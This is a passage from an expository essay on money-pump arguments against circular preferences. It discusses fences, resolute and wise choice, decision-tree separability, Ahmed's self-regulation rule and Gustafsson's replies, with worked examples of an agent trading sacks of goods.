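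| 3 | 0.9025 B | 0.857 A, so accept | 0.815 C, so refuse |
| 4 | 0.857 A | 0.774 B, so refuse | 0.815 C, so accept |

Both patterns are stable and continue forever. In the first, the agent makes one trade and keeps 0.95 C, while in the second it refuses the first offer and keeps its sack of A.

Strict alternation is the only stable prediction. The agent can't expect to refuse two offers in a row, because it would accept the first of them. It can't expect to accept two in a row and then refuse, because accepting the first would lead to two trades. And it can't expect to accept every offer from some point on. The argument works for any fee below 10 per cent.

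When the merchant announces the number of offers, that number determines which pattern the agent follows. With no last offer, the pattern depends only on what the agent expects itself to do. At the start it prefers the first pattern, because it prefers C to A, and it can settle on that pattern by putting a fence after one trade. It doesn't need a vow to keep to the fence, because it refuses B when it expects that, if it accepted, it would take the third offer too and finish with 0.857 A.

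The position of the fence has an unexpected effect. Suppose the agent has a lock that will prevent all trading after five trades. The lock turns the endless chain into a list of five offers, and with an odd number of offers the agent makes one trade and stops. If the lock takes effect after six trades instead, the agent makes none. Gandhi, by contrast, would take all five pills he is allowed.

### Moving the fence

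At the second offer, the agent may notice that its reason for choosing the fence is also a reason to move it. It holds C and prefers B, so it could resolve to make one more trade and then stop, which would be the other stable pattern. Gandhi is in the same position when, at 95 per cent, he wants to set his own fence at 90.

An agent that expected to trade without end would refuse the third offer, and if it would refuse the third, it can safely accept the second. This is a problem for the argument that an agent that moves its fence once will keep moving it, and so should be scared into stopping by the prospect of endless trades, as Alexander is by the thought of playing all night.

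The fence therefore has to depend on a smaller threat, that crossing it would lead to one trade too many. The agent has reason to expect this only if it still counts offers from the beginning. The start comes only once, which gives "one trade from the start" an advantage over "one trade from here", a rule available at every offer. Alexander makes a related point about his game. Midnight is a natural limit, but someone who first thinks about the problem at 12:01 would find 12:10 a poor one and might do better with the end of the current turn.

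An agent that doesn't care where it started could therefore switch patterns at the second offer, and its predictions would still be consistent. Its preferences are compatible with the fence, but also with other patterns.

### Endless offers to an agent without a cycle

An agent with orderly preferences can't protect itself in the same way. Gustafsson describes an exploiter who offers it more and more money in an endless series. The agent can refuse any offer and leave with its winnings, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give all the money back and pay extra.

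This agent prefers more money to less. Gustafsson argues that backward induction can't require it to accept every trade, because an agent that foresaw the result would refuse at the start. But no stopping point seems right either. He considers stopping after a googolplex of trades, a number too long to write out, and objects that an agent who got that far would prefer to continue for another googolplex.

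This agent has no stable predictions. Suppose it expects to refuse at some point and again at a later one. At the earlier point it would do better to accept and leave later with more money. So a stable prediction can contain at most one refusal, after which the agent accepts every offer for ever. But an agent that expected to accept for ever would refuse. The cyclic trader has two stable predictions because going past its fence leads to something worse, whereas the agent with orderly preferences always does better by going a little further.

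Gustafsson suggests the agent might refuse each offer with some very small probability. It would then be certain to stop trading eventually, as long as it didn't randomize again when the result was to refuse.

A binding fence would also solve the problem. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss such series in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They defend standard decision theory even though it leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, arguing that such a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if the agent would have avoided it by binding itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks we should reject this defence and shows that accepting it would affect several other debates in decision theory.

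### A merchant who keeps asking

Now suppose the merchant repeats any offer the agent refuses, as in the money pump that worked against the sophisticated chooser. This time nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, because after each round there is a 1% chance that the merchant leaves for good.

Suppose the agent plans to stop after one trade, but expects that if it ever made the second, it would also make the third and then stop. After the first trade it holds 0.95 C, which it can keep by refusing every further offer. If it crosses the fence by making the second trade, it has a 99 per cent chance of ending up with 0.857 A and a 1 per cent chance that the merchant leaves while it holds 0.9025 B. It much prefers the C to the A, so it refuses. It faces the same choice in the next round and refuses again.

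The agent starts with A and accepts, because refusing would only delay the trade and risk missing it. Trading once is therefore stable against this merchant too.

The fence fails if he is too likely to leave after a round. The agent values 0.9025 B about as much as 1.003 C, and 0.857 A about as much as 0.772 C. If it weighs these amounts by their probabilities, it will cross the fence when the chance of his leaving is above 77 per cent. The dean who rolled a die after each trade, and stopped unless he got a six, would be over that limit, with a chance of about 83 per cent.

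Against a merchant this persistent, the agent's prediction that it will always trade is stable, because an agent that expects to accept every later offer should accept this one too, for the same reason as when it knew the number of rounds. It would make a hundred trades on average, and a hundred trades would leave it with 0.6 per cent of a sack.

An agent that thinks "if I cross this line, I'll never stop" can therefore be right, and the prospect of endless trades gives it a stronger reason to respect the fence than the prospect of two more did.

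The fence could also be at no trades, or two, or ten, as long as the agent expects that going any further would mean making at least two more trades. None of these stopping points is best, because the agent prefers one trade to none, two trades to one, and none to two. One trade is the only stopping point that it prefers to keeping its original sack, so it has some reason to stop there.

### When the agent knows the last round

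Suppose the merchant now announces that there will be exactly a hundred rounds. In the last round, an agent that has kept to its fence holds C, and the merchant offers B. No trades can follow, so the agent accepts.

Backward induction then leads the agent to accept in every earlier round too, as it did over three rounds. The fence fails, and the agent makes a hundred trades. The announcement has this effect even though the last round is far off.

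The usual doubt about trust after a mistake is fairly strong here. An agent still holding C at round ninety-nine would have refused B ninety-seven times, and might reasonably conclude that it keeps to its fences. The argument assumes the agent would ignore this record when predicting its choice in the last round. But the last round itself requires no prediction, and the agent still prefers B there.

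The merchant could instead keep the number of rounds secret but announce the last offer when he makes it. An agent with a fence after one trade would hold C until then and swap it for B, finishing with 0.9025 B, which it likes less than its original sack. It should instead keep A until the last offer and make its single trade then.

Knowing which round is the last does Gandhi no harm. If the buyer repeats refused offers for a hundred rounds, a Gandhi with foresight refuses until five rounds remain and then takes five pills, which leaves him at 95 per cent. If he took one earlier, he would drop to 99 per cent, still wait for the last five rounds, and end up at 94.

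### Self-enforcing and imposed fences

A fence is self-enforcing if the agent prefers to stop whenever it reaches the line, because of where it expects the remaining offers to lead. If those expectations would instead make the agent prefer to cross, the fence is imposed, and something else has to hold the agent back.

The same limit can be self-enforcing in one situation and imposed in another, depending on whether the agent would get more by stopping or by going on.

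| Fence | If it stops | If it crosses | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade, refusal ends the series, no last offer | 0.95 C | 0.857 A | self-enforcing |
| One trade, refusal ends the series, four offers | 0.95 C | 0.9025 B | imposed |
| One trade, repeated offers, last round unknown | 0.95 C | almost certainly 0.857 A | self-enforcing |
| One trade, repeated offers, in a known last round | 0.95 C | 0.9025 B | imposed |
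| Five pills, next stop at 89 per cent | 95 per cent | 89 per cent | self-enforcing |
| Five pills, next stop at 90 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | imposed |

The first and third rows assume that the agent expects crossing to lead to two trades.

An agent needs no resources to set up a self-enforcing fence, but the fence lasts only as long as the expectation behind it. An agent with the means to impose a fence can put it wherever it likes, and that fence can survive a change of expectation. Gandhi's friend and Jones's time lock are one kind of means, which works by penalising or removing the later choice.

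An oath with no penalty, by contrast, leaves the later choice open. To keep it, the agent must refuse something it prefers at that moment. An agent in the Upfront Money Pump would need this kind of fence to keep A for free. It would have to turn down C at the last offer, even though it prefers C to A and no further trades would follow.

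## Whether an agent can simply stick to a plan

When the merchant asks for a small fee to leave at once, the agent could refuse and resolve to refuse B and C as well. It would then keep A for free, whereas a sophisticated chooser pays and ends up with A⁻. The two agents have the same preferences and information, but the resolute agent does better by those preferences.

Edward McClennen used advantages of this kind to argue for resolute choice. His resolute chooser considers the outcome each plan would lead to and picks a plan whose outcome is worth having.

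The plan to keep A is hard to follow only at the third offer. Refusing the first offer means keeping A rather than A⁻, and refusing the second means keeping A rather than taking B. The agent prefers A both times, as long as it trusts itself to go on refusing. At the third offer, the merchant offers C for A, and no more offers follow. The agent prefers C to A, so it would need some other reason to refuse.

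McClennen's answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* was that the agent would no longer prefer C by then. As Rabinowicz explains the view, adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates its later options. At the start, the agent thinks that only C is worth choosing out of A and C. Once it has committed to the plan and begun to carry it out, it thinks that only A is worth choosing, so it can refuse C without a struggle.

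The later self also has something to gain from following the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen saw the earlier self as partly in control of the later one, and thought the later self has an incentive to cooperate when resoluteness gives the best result. At the third offer, the resolute agent's later self holds A. If the agent's later selves habitually ignored its plans, the agent would have paid at the outset and would now hold A⁻.

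McClennen was less sure how resoluteness works. In 1997 he thought the best account would probably combine changed preferences, an inability to depart from the plan, and a higher-order preference for steadfastness, but he admitted he hadn't yet worked out one that fully satisfied him. Gustafsson considers these ideas separately, along with some others, and argues that none of them rescues an agent with circular preferences.

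### Choosing from the whole cycle

To stick to a plan, the agent must first choose one, which means comparing A, A⁻, B and C all at once. None of them is best, because the agent prefers C to A, A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, and B to C.

Rabinowicz's distinction between benign and vicious cycles matters here, because only a benign cycle leaves an option on the full list that is worth choosing.

He gives the example of a lawn that people can cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so each extra crossing seems like an improvement. But enough crossings ruin the grass, which is worse than no crossings at all. These preferences form a cycle, yet someone looking at the full list of options can still choose sensibly by stopping just before the damage outweighs the time saved. One more crossing would still look better when compared only with stopping there.

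If the cycle is vicious, a resolute agent can't choose a plan to stick to, because no plan leads to an outcome worth choosing. McClennen avoids the problem by requiring any reasonable method of evaluation to leave the agent with at least one acceptable option. This is a strong assumption, since the original complaint against Mr. S. was that he couldn't make a rational choice among the three jobs.

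The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson takes from Thomas Schwartz and gave the naive professor, does leave the agent something to choose. It rejects an option only if the agent prefers some rival to that option and to everything the agent likes less than that option. The table shows the rule applied to the four outcomes, again assuming that the agent prefers C to A⁻.

| Option | What beats it | What it beats | Permitted? |
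|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A⁻, B | yes |
| A⁻ | A, C | B | no, because A also beats B |
| B | A, A⁻ | C | yes |
| C | B | A, A⁻ | yes |

A resolute agent that follows this rule never plans to pay the merchant, but this protection comes partly from the rule. Schwartz also proposed a rule that permits every outcome in a cycle if nothing outside the cycle beats any of them. All four outcomes belong to such a cycle, so an agent using that rule could resolve to pay the fee and then pay it. The same can happen under the Uncovered-Choice Rule if the agent has the strange second cycle in which it prefers A⁻ to C. A⁻ then beats both B and C, and only A beats A⁻, but A doesn't beat C.

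The rule also gives the agent no reason to aim for A in particular. Aiming for C or B avoids the fee too, but each plan requires the agent to go against its preferences once. To get C, it must turn down B at the second offer, although it prefers B to C. To get B, it must refuse to pay at the first offer, although it prefers A⁻ to B. The plan to pay is the only one that never requires the agent to go against a preference.

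Rabinowicz reports a further difficulty raised by Howard Sobel. As the agent becomes convinced that it will choose A, its expectations change, and another option may begin to look more attractive. If the same happens whenever it settles on B or C, even a benign cycle could leave a resolute agent unable to choose rationally.

### Refusing C while still preferring it

Suppose the agent has settled on A. The most direct way to be resolute is to refuse C at the third offer despite preferring it. Gustafsson finds this approach in work by David Gauthier and Lara Buchak and objects that it is irrational. The descriptions of A and C are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so if the agent still prefers C, it has no reason left to keep A.

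Gauthier argues that the agent should compare following its plan with never having made one. Without the plan, it would have paid and would now have A⁻, which is worse than the A it has with the plan. Gustafsson accepts that this is a good reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is a reason to carry it out. At the third offer, A⁻ is no longer available, and the agent can only choose between A and C.

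The defender can also reply using Rabinowicz's account of preference. If preferring C to A means only that the agent should choose C when A and C are the only options, the preference doesn't settle what the agent should do partway through a plan chosen from four options. The agent might still treat the third offer as part of that larger choice. This reply works only if A⁻ and B can affect what is rational after the agent can no longer choose them.

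### Coming to prefer A, and taxing one's trades

If the agent instead changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, as McClennen suggested in his book, it has no trouble refusing C. Gustafsson replies that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments," because the agent then has to give up its circular preferences to avoid paying, as critics of those preferences say it should.

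The best reply is probably that the change can be small and temporary. The agent needs to prefer A to C only until the merchant leaves, and if someone offers it a free choice between them next week, it can take C. The agent can therefore suspend its cycle when a merchant appears, without giving it up permanently. Gustafsson could answer that the agent is still safe only while it has no cycle. He also holds that preferences which would force an agent to be irrational in one situation are irrational in every situation, so suspending the cycle wouldn't be enough.

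The self-imposed tax on trades is a practical version of the same idea. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped* expected a mostly rational agent that knew its preferences were circular to modify itself in this way. While the taxed agent holds A, it behaves as if it had come to like C less.

The agent with the sacks accepts a swap only if it expects more than 0.9 of a sack in return, after tax. The merchant later offers a full sack of B and then a full sack of C. A 12 per cent tax makes the sack of C count as 0.88, so the agent would refuse it. Knowing this, it also refuses B and the demand for a fee, and keeps its A.

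A smaller tax makes the agent willing to pay more than it would with no tax, because it makes the later trade less attractive without stopping it. At 5 per cent, the sack of C counts as 0.95 of a sack, so the agent would still take it. To avoid that, it would take B at the second offer, but the tax makes the B count as 0.95 of a sack too. The agent values that much B as highly as 0.855 of a sack of A, so it will pay up to 14.5 per cent of its A at the outset to avoid the later trade, compared with 10 per cent without the tax.

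Even the 12 per cent tax fails if the merchant makes his last offer more generous. Suppose he announces an offer of 1.05 sacks of C. After tax this counts as 0.924 of a sack, which is enough for the agent to accept. It would then take B first, and the B counts as 0.88 of a sack, worth about 0.79 of a sack of A. So the agent will pay almost 21 per cent at the start. The larger offer costs the merchant nothing because he never has to deliver the C.

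Another commenter suggested a tax equal to the losses the agent expects from later trades. This tax has no effect at the third offer, because no later trades remain.

### Being unable to take C, and buying a lock

McClennen's second idea was that an agent that adopts a plan might become unable to depart from it. The agent would keep A because it couldn't accept C. Gustafsson thinks this misdescribes planning. Someone who has resolved to refuse a second drink can still pick up the glass, even if they never do.

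He adds that if a resolution really did remove the later options, making one would be a separate move at the start, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. It should then appear in the decision tree:

```
choice 1 --pay the merchant--------> A⁻
   |
   |------refuse and bind oneself--> A, less the cost of binding
   |
   |------refuse without binding---> B
```

The original tree had no such branch, so an agent that escapes by taking it has solved a different problem. Gustafsson makes the same point about agents that can change their preferences at will, since they have two ways of refusing the first offer.

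Rabinowicz disagrees about ordinary resolutions. He says a resolute agent has to decide again each time the merchant makes an offer. Since it could still accept, a plan to refuse everything is a series of choices already in the decision tree and needs no new branch. This seems right, but if the agent can deviate from its plan, we again have to explain why it would refuse C.

A real precommitment, such as Jones's time lock, adds a branch to the decision tree. Jon Elster recommended such devices for an agent that foresees a change in its preferences. According to Verbeek, he did so because, on the orthodox theory, an agent that merely stuck to its plan would be choosing against its strongest preference at the time. The agent with circular preferences does not expect them to change, but a lock would help it in the same way.

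A $5 lock is worth buying if the merchant wants $20 to leave, but not if he wants $4. The lock therefore limits what he can charge to just under its price. In the ruinous version of the pump, where the agent would otherwise pay over a million dollars, a $5 lock saves it almost all of that money, though only a free lock lets it keep both A and all its money.

Gustafsson defends his argument by pointing out that we can imagine a situation in which binding oneself, or changing one's preferences, costs more than the merchant's fee. The agent then prefers to pay the merchant, and the extra branch makes no difference. A resolution is harder to price than a lock, but perhaps firm resolutions give this agent a headache that it would pay $20 to avoid. That is far-fetched, but Gustafsson needs only a possible case, and an agent that ranked the goods without a cycle wouldn't need the resolution.

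### Caring about the plan, or about having paid for nothing

The agent might also refuse C because it cares about keeping to its plan. McClennen at one point described this as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its overall preferences from the start. Descriptions of the outcomes at the third offer should then include whether the agent kept to its plan, as in "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it". An agent can prefer the first to the second even if it prefers C to A when no plan is involved.

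He objects that, in this version, the plan gives the agent nothing to care about. The agent made the plan to avoid paying, and at the third offer it is no longer asked to pay. Even when it made the plan, it preferred C to A. He therefore thinks it irrational to value the plan for its own sake.

An agent could instead care about not paying for something it could have kept for free. It might prefer A⁻ to B in general, but prefer B to "A⁻, when I could have kept A". This concern stops it from paying the merchant, but doesn't let it keep A. Once the agent has refused to pay, neither of the other offers involves a needless payment, so its usual preferences apply. It would take C at the third offer, so it takes B at the second. The agent with the sacks would value B as highly as 0.9 of a sack of A, so if the merchant had asked for only 1 per cent, the agent would have given up ten times as much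 to avoid being exploited.

Gustafsson thinks this concern is irrational too. The agent knows at the first offer that it won't end up with A for free, so it should treat the free A as already lost. Resenting the fee because of that loss would be like letting a sunk cost affect the decision.

The strongest reply is that people often care, quite reasonably, about how an outcome came about. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather flip a coin than choose. Once the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail, and that preference depends on a flip that could have gone the other way.

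Gustafsson accepts that the mother is rational, but explains her preference by the outcomes themselves. Getting the treat fairly is different from getting it unfairly, and it is reasonable to care about the difference. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The fair and unfair treats are then different outcomes, while A⁻ is the same outcome whether or not the agent could have kept A.

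Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because otherwise someone could excuse any series of choices by adding enough detail to the outcomes, and no choices could show that an agent's preferences were circular. But Gustafsson acknowledges that he is departing from a purely formal decision theory, which would let agents care about anything. His case against the resolute agent therefore depends partly on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Many people dislike handing money to someone who has done nothing for them, and this dislike isn't obviously irrational.

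Describing outcomes more finely doesn't help a defender of circular preferences much, though, because it may remove the cycle. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, one contributor points out that an agent that happily pays to go from A to B to C for ever may like that history of the world, and its preferences between whole histories need not be circular. Likewise, an agent that prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it" may have an orderly ranking once we describe everything it cares about.

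### Whether lost options can still matter

Several of these disputes depend on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. At the third offer, the agent can reach A and C, so by this principle it should choose as it would if it had just found A and been offered C for it. The plan it made, the fee it refused and the B it turned down matter only if they change A or C themselves.

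Under separability, an agent can remember every earlier offer, but the memory gives it no reason to choose differently when the remaining outcomes are the same. Some readers of Gustafsson's book object online that separability assumes an agent without memory. They argue that an agent that remembered the earlier offers could look at the whole tree, choose an ending in which it hasn't paid for nothing, and stick to the plan that leads there. Since separability already allows memory, their objection amounts to the claim that agents should sometimes act on what they remember, even when it gives them no new information about what they can still get.

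An agent with a memory could simply refuse any trade that completes a money pump. Here, this rule stops the agent from paying at the start, but it still allows the agent to take C at the end, because C is free. If the agent otherwise follows its preferences, it will therefore finish with B, as it did when it cared about needless payments. To keep A, it has to remember its plan and treat it as binding.

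*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay on Gustafsson's book, makes a more ambitious objection. It rejects separability in defence of updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have wanted to adopt before anything happened, even when doing so no longer benefits them. The essay adds that Gustafsson's replies to foresight and to resolute choice themselves rely on separability. This is a fair criticism of his claim that the reasons for a plan no longer apply once the agent has refused to pay, but his claim that nobody should act against their all-things-considered preference is harder to dismiss in this way.

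Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the standard illustration of why an agent might want to be updateless. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. If he considers only what he can still gain, he won't pay, and a driver who can predict this will leave him in the desert. An updateless man would pay, so a driver who can predict this will take him to town.

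The agent facing the merchant is partly like the hitchhiker, with its own prediction at the first offer playing the role of the driver's. If it can predict that it will refuse C, it can safely refuse to pay. But the hitchhiker knows which policy he wants, because he would much rather pay than stay in the desert. The agent with a cycle compares policies that lead to A, A⁻, B and C, and its preferences among them are circular too. Before hearing any offers, it prefers a policy of taking C to one of keeping A. An updateless agent therefore still needs something like the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which rules out paying but allows it to aim for A, B or C.

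Rejecting separability also doesn't commit anyone to defending circular preferences. *On Money-Pump Arguments* ends by accepting transitivity and suggests that an apparent violation may be something more complicated.

### Counting only the plans one would carry out

Rabinowicz rejects separability too, but doesn't think that rationality requires an agent to be resolute. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), he proposed a middle position called wise choice. A wise chooser discards any plan it would abandon after adopting it, and chooses among the outcomes of the rest.

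Wise choice differs from sophisticated choice because it allows a plan to influence later choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts that it will take C at the third offer because it prefers C to A. A wise chooser considers what it would do at that offer after resolving to keep A, and it may predict that it would refuse C.

Wise choice differs from resolute choice by giving up what Rabinowicz calls reduction to normal form, the assumption that facing the three offers one after another is equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start. A wise chooser doesn't treat the two as equivalent, because it may be able to choose a plan that it couldn't then carry out.

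How a wise chooser responds to the merchant therefore depends on its self-control. The table is for an agent that can always either pay or refuse and then take B, and that uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule.

| Resolutions the agent would keep | Outcomes it can plan for | Outcomes the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first offer | A⁻, B | A⁻ |
| To turn down B, but not C | A⁻, B, C | A⁻, B, C |
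| To turn down both | A, A⁻, B, C | A, B, C |

The agent in the first row pays, as a sophisticated chooser would. The agent in the last row has no reason to pay and can keep A if it aims to.

The middle row shows a less expected result, for an agent whose resolution would last through the second offer but fail by the third. This agent could avoid the fee by holding out for C, which it prefers to A⁻. But the rule now permits it to pay, because it can't plan for A, the only option that ruled out A⁻.

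Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, still favours wise choice. A wise agent predicts its later choices from the preferences it has now about what to do in each situation it might later be in, where the situation includes what it has done and planned. He concludes that one can treat wise choice as sophisticated choice by describing the problem more fully, but that doing so has drawbacks and limits.

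On this view, the agent in the first row makes no mistake when it pays. Rabinowicz describes self-control over time as an ability that varies between people and is usually greater over short periods than long ones. Training can improve it, and some of the variation may be genetic. Sobel (2001) reached a similar view in *Money Pumps* about George, an agent with circular preferences whom the persistent merchant ruins. George would be safe if he could make resolute choices, but Sobel calls his inability to do so a misfortune rather than a fault.

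## A random starting good: when a fence costs money

In every case so far, the agent knew which good it would start with. Suppose instead that it will receive A, B or C at random, with a one-in-three chance of each. A merchant will then offer, for a penny, to swap that good for the next one in the cycle. The agent cares far less about a penny than about which good it has, so it will want to swap whatever it receives.

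| Draw | Chance | Receives in the swap | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | C | C, less a penny |
| B | 1/3 | A | A, less a penny |
| C | 1/3 | B | B, less a penny |

The last column contains each good once, so an agent that always swaps has the same chance of ending up with each good as before, but is certain to end up a penny poorer.

If the agent expects to go all the way round the cycle once it starts, it will keep the good it draws, but if it could set a fence after one trade, it would make that trade. Before the draw, it should hope that it won't be able to set a fence, because the fence would cost it a penny without changing its chances of ending up with each good. After the draw, it wants a fence because it could then trade for a good it prefers. If it has drawn A, for example, it could have C for a penny.

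### Committing not to commit

Before the draw, the agent might try to commit itself to making no commitments afterwards. This is consistent, because the agent makes the commitments at different times and they rule out different things. Suppose it owns a time lock like Jones's, which it could set to stop all trading after one swap. Before the draw, it would pay up to a penny for someone to take the lock away. Without the lock, it would be afraid to start trading and would keep what it drew.

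The agent must get rid of the lock in a way it can't undo. Once it has drawn A, it would pay much more than a penny to get the lock back, because with it the agent could safely trade for C. If a locksmith next door sells another lock, the agent will buy it and trade for C, and will end up worse off than if it had kept the old one.

A simpler plan is to set the lock before the draw so that it blocks every trade. This is also a fence, so the agent doesn't oppose all fences before the draw, only one that would let it make a single trade.

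All of this assumes that an agent without a fence wouldn't trade, which depends on what the merchant offers. If he makes only one offer, there is no second trade for a fence to prevent. The agent swaps and loses its penny with or without the lock, and only a fence that rules out every trade would save the penny.

If the merchant announces several offers and leaves when the agent refuses one, a sophisticated chooser makes one trade when the number of offers is odd and none when it is even. The good it has drawn doesn't matter, because the cycle is symmetric. It loses a penny with three offers and nothing with four. An agent that already held A would have paid the merchant to withdraw the fourth offer, but before the draw the same agent would pay him up to a penny to add it.

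With endless offers, the loss depends on which stopping pattern the agent expects to follow. (This assumes the merchant takes 5 per cent of the goods each time, because an agent paying in pennies would eventually run out and the offers would end.) In one stable pattern the agent trades once and stops, and in the other it refuses the first offer. Before the draw it prefers the pattern without a trade, which leaves its chances intact, but after the draw it prefers to trade once.

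Giving up the lock doesn't help here, because a self-enforcing fence consists only of what the agent expects itself to do. If it expects that a second trade would lead to a third, it can safely stop after one, and it will still lose the 5 per cent.

### A cycle among plans

The agent could also plan to swap after some draws and not others. In the table, A⁻, B⁻ and C⁻ are A, B and C less a penny.

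| Plan | If it draws A | If it draws B | If it draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A | B | C |
| Swap only B | A | A⁻ | C |
| Swap B or C | A | A⁻ | B⁻ |
| Always swap | C⁻ | A⁻ | B⁻ |

Each plan differs from the one above it for only one result of the draw, and in that case it gives the agent something it prefers. So the agent seems to have reason to move down the table one row at a time. But it prefers the top row to the bottom one, because both give it the same chances and only the bottom one costs a penny. Its preferences among plans are therefore circular too. Jones was in a similar position with her three pints of ice cream, but she owned one of each flavour, while this agent has a one-in-three chance of each good.

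The conflict comes from two principles that Gustafsson sets out for comparing gambles. Equiprobable dominance pairs each possible result of one gamble with an equally likely result of another. If every result in the second is just a worse version of its partner in the first, the agent should prefer the first. Eventwise dominance compares what the gambles give under each possible outcome of the draw. If one gamble gives something the agent prefers under every outcome, the agent should prefer that gamble.

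Both principles are hard to deny, but an agent with circular preferences can't satisfy both. Equiprobable dominance requires it to prefer never swapping to always swapping, and eventwise dominance requires the reverse. Anyone who accepts both principles therefore has an argument against circular preferences that doesn't need a merchant or a series of offers.

In *A risky challenge for intransitive preferences*, Timothy Luke Williamson argues that a defender of intransitive preferences must either give them up, reject statewise dominance (another name for comparing gambles event by event), or accept that someone may have to pay to relabel the tickets of a fair lottery.

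Suppose ticket 1 wins A, ticket 2 wins B and ticket 3 wins C, and the agent holds one ticket but doesn't know which. For a penny, the organiser will change the labels so that the tickets win C, A and B instead. The agent's chance of each prize stays at one in three, yet whichever ticket it holds, it prefers the new prize to the old one. Williamson calls it bizarre to require the agent to pay for this. Rejecting statewise dominance is also uncomfortable, because the agent would then turn down the new labels despite knowing that it would prefer the new prize whichever ticket it held.

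### Ahmed's rule of self-regulation

After every draw, an agent that had resolved never to swap would have to turn down something it preferred. Arif Ahmed (2017), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, proposed a rule that needs less self-control. He thinks many people probably have circular preferences, and he wanted a way to make sequential choices that would protect them from the newer money pumps.

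An agent that follows his rule, called self-regulation, first considers the outcomes of all its available plans and asks which of them it would pick from the full list. It then avoids, if it can, any move after which rational choices could lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked. Gustafsson notes that Cubitt and Sugden suggested a similar idea in 2001.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the full list of possible outcomes is A, A⁻, B and C, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule lets the agent pick any of these except A⁻. Self-regulation therefore requires the agent to refuse to pay the merchant to leave, because paying gives it A⁻, whereas after refusing it can end up only with A, B or C.

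After that, the agent could have picked any of the outcomes still available, so self-regulation lets it follow its forecasts as usual. It would take C at the last offer, so it takes B before that. It has swapped A for something it likes less, but it hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free.

The agent never has to turn down C for the sake of a plan. It goes against its preferences only at the first offer, when it expects that refusing would leave it with B, and it prefers A⁻ to B.

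Gustafsson's first reply is that this refusal to pay is still irrational. A self-regulating agent has the same preferences and the same trust in its own rationality as before, so the proof by contradiction he developed with Rabinowicz still applies. He considers this the main problem with Ahmed's defence.

Ahmed has answered that the agent still avoids exploitation, even if backward induction shows that it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, because he is asking whether rationality forbids circular preferences. But Ahmed's answer is relevant to the claim that Rabinowicz called Exploitability, which Ahmed set out to resist in his paper. A merchant can't collect his fee from an agent that refuses to pay, whether or not the refusal is rational.

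Ahmed also suggests that the agent should treat its later choices as fixed and make a move whose outcome it would have picked from the full list. This would justify refusing to pay, because the agent could have picked B but not A⁻. Gustafsson objects that the suggestion is basically self-regulation again, so it assumes what Ahmed needs to show.

He adds that it is compatible with backward induction for anyone who satisfies expected utility theory, the standard theory that ranks gambles by the average value of their results, weighted by probability. Someone who finds both rules plausible can therefore blame the conflict between them on the agent's preferences rather than give up either one.

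### Paying before the draw to avoid a swap after it

Self-regulation tells the agent to avoid unacceptable outcomes only if it can, so a merchant might try to leave it with no acceptable move. The Three-Way Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from work by John Cantwell, is an attempt to do this. The agent first chooses one of three branches:

- a choice between A⁻ and B
- a choice between B⁻ and C
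- a choice between C⁻ and A

On each branch, the agent prefers the good with the fee. It therefore pays for a good it could have had for free on another branch, and self-regulation can't prevent this.

But the merchant can't predict which branch the agent will choose. If the agent started with A, it may finish with C⁻, which it prefers to A, and the merchant will have had to give up C. Ahmed pointed out that this makes the scheme look unprofitable, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz added that the agent may not have paid for anything it already had. Gustafsson accepts that the scheme fails.

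His own Self-Regulation Money Pump uses a draw, like the puzzle, so the merchant doesn't have to predict which good the agent will choose. The agent is again about to receive A, B or C. Before the draw, the merchant offers to leave it alone for a penny. If the agent refuses, he will return after the draw and offer the usual swap for two pennies. With a second minus sign for the second penny, the possible results are:

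| Draw | Pays before the draw | Refuses, then swaps | Refuses both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A⁻ | C⁻⁻ | A |
| B | B⁻ | A⁻⁻ | B |
| C | C⁻ | B⁻⁻ | C |

After the draw, the agent would accept the swap in every row, since two pennies are still too little to outweigh its preference. Refusing to pay at the outset therefore gives it the same three chances as paying, but costs two pennies instead of one. So the agent pays the penny, although it could have had the last column for free.

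This agent is like one that pays to lose its lock. Before the draw, both agents expect to make a trade afterward that they don't currently want, and both pay a smaller amount to prevent it. Here the payment goes to the merchant who would have made the swap.

The agent also doesn't need to trust itself after a mistake. By backward induction, it should pay before the draw, and accept the swap if it reaches that point. Either move ends the series, so this pump is BI-terminating too.

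According to Gustafsson, self-regulation doesn't help because the agent can't avoid an unacceptable result. The agent prefers the untouched draw to both results it expects its first move could lead to. He concludes that both are unacceptable under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, so self-regulation forbids neither, and the agent is free to follow its preference and pay.

This step is open to doubt because the rule rejects an option only if a single rival beats both that option and everything it beats. The agent can also plan to swap after some draws but not others. If it compares plans one draw at a time, it prefers always swapping to swapping only B or C, and swapping only B or C to never swapping. Never swapping then doesn't beat everything that always swapping beats, so the rule may permit the agent to plan on always swapping.

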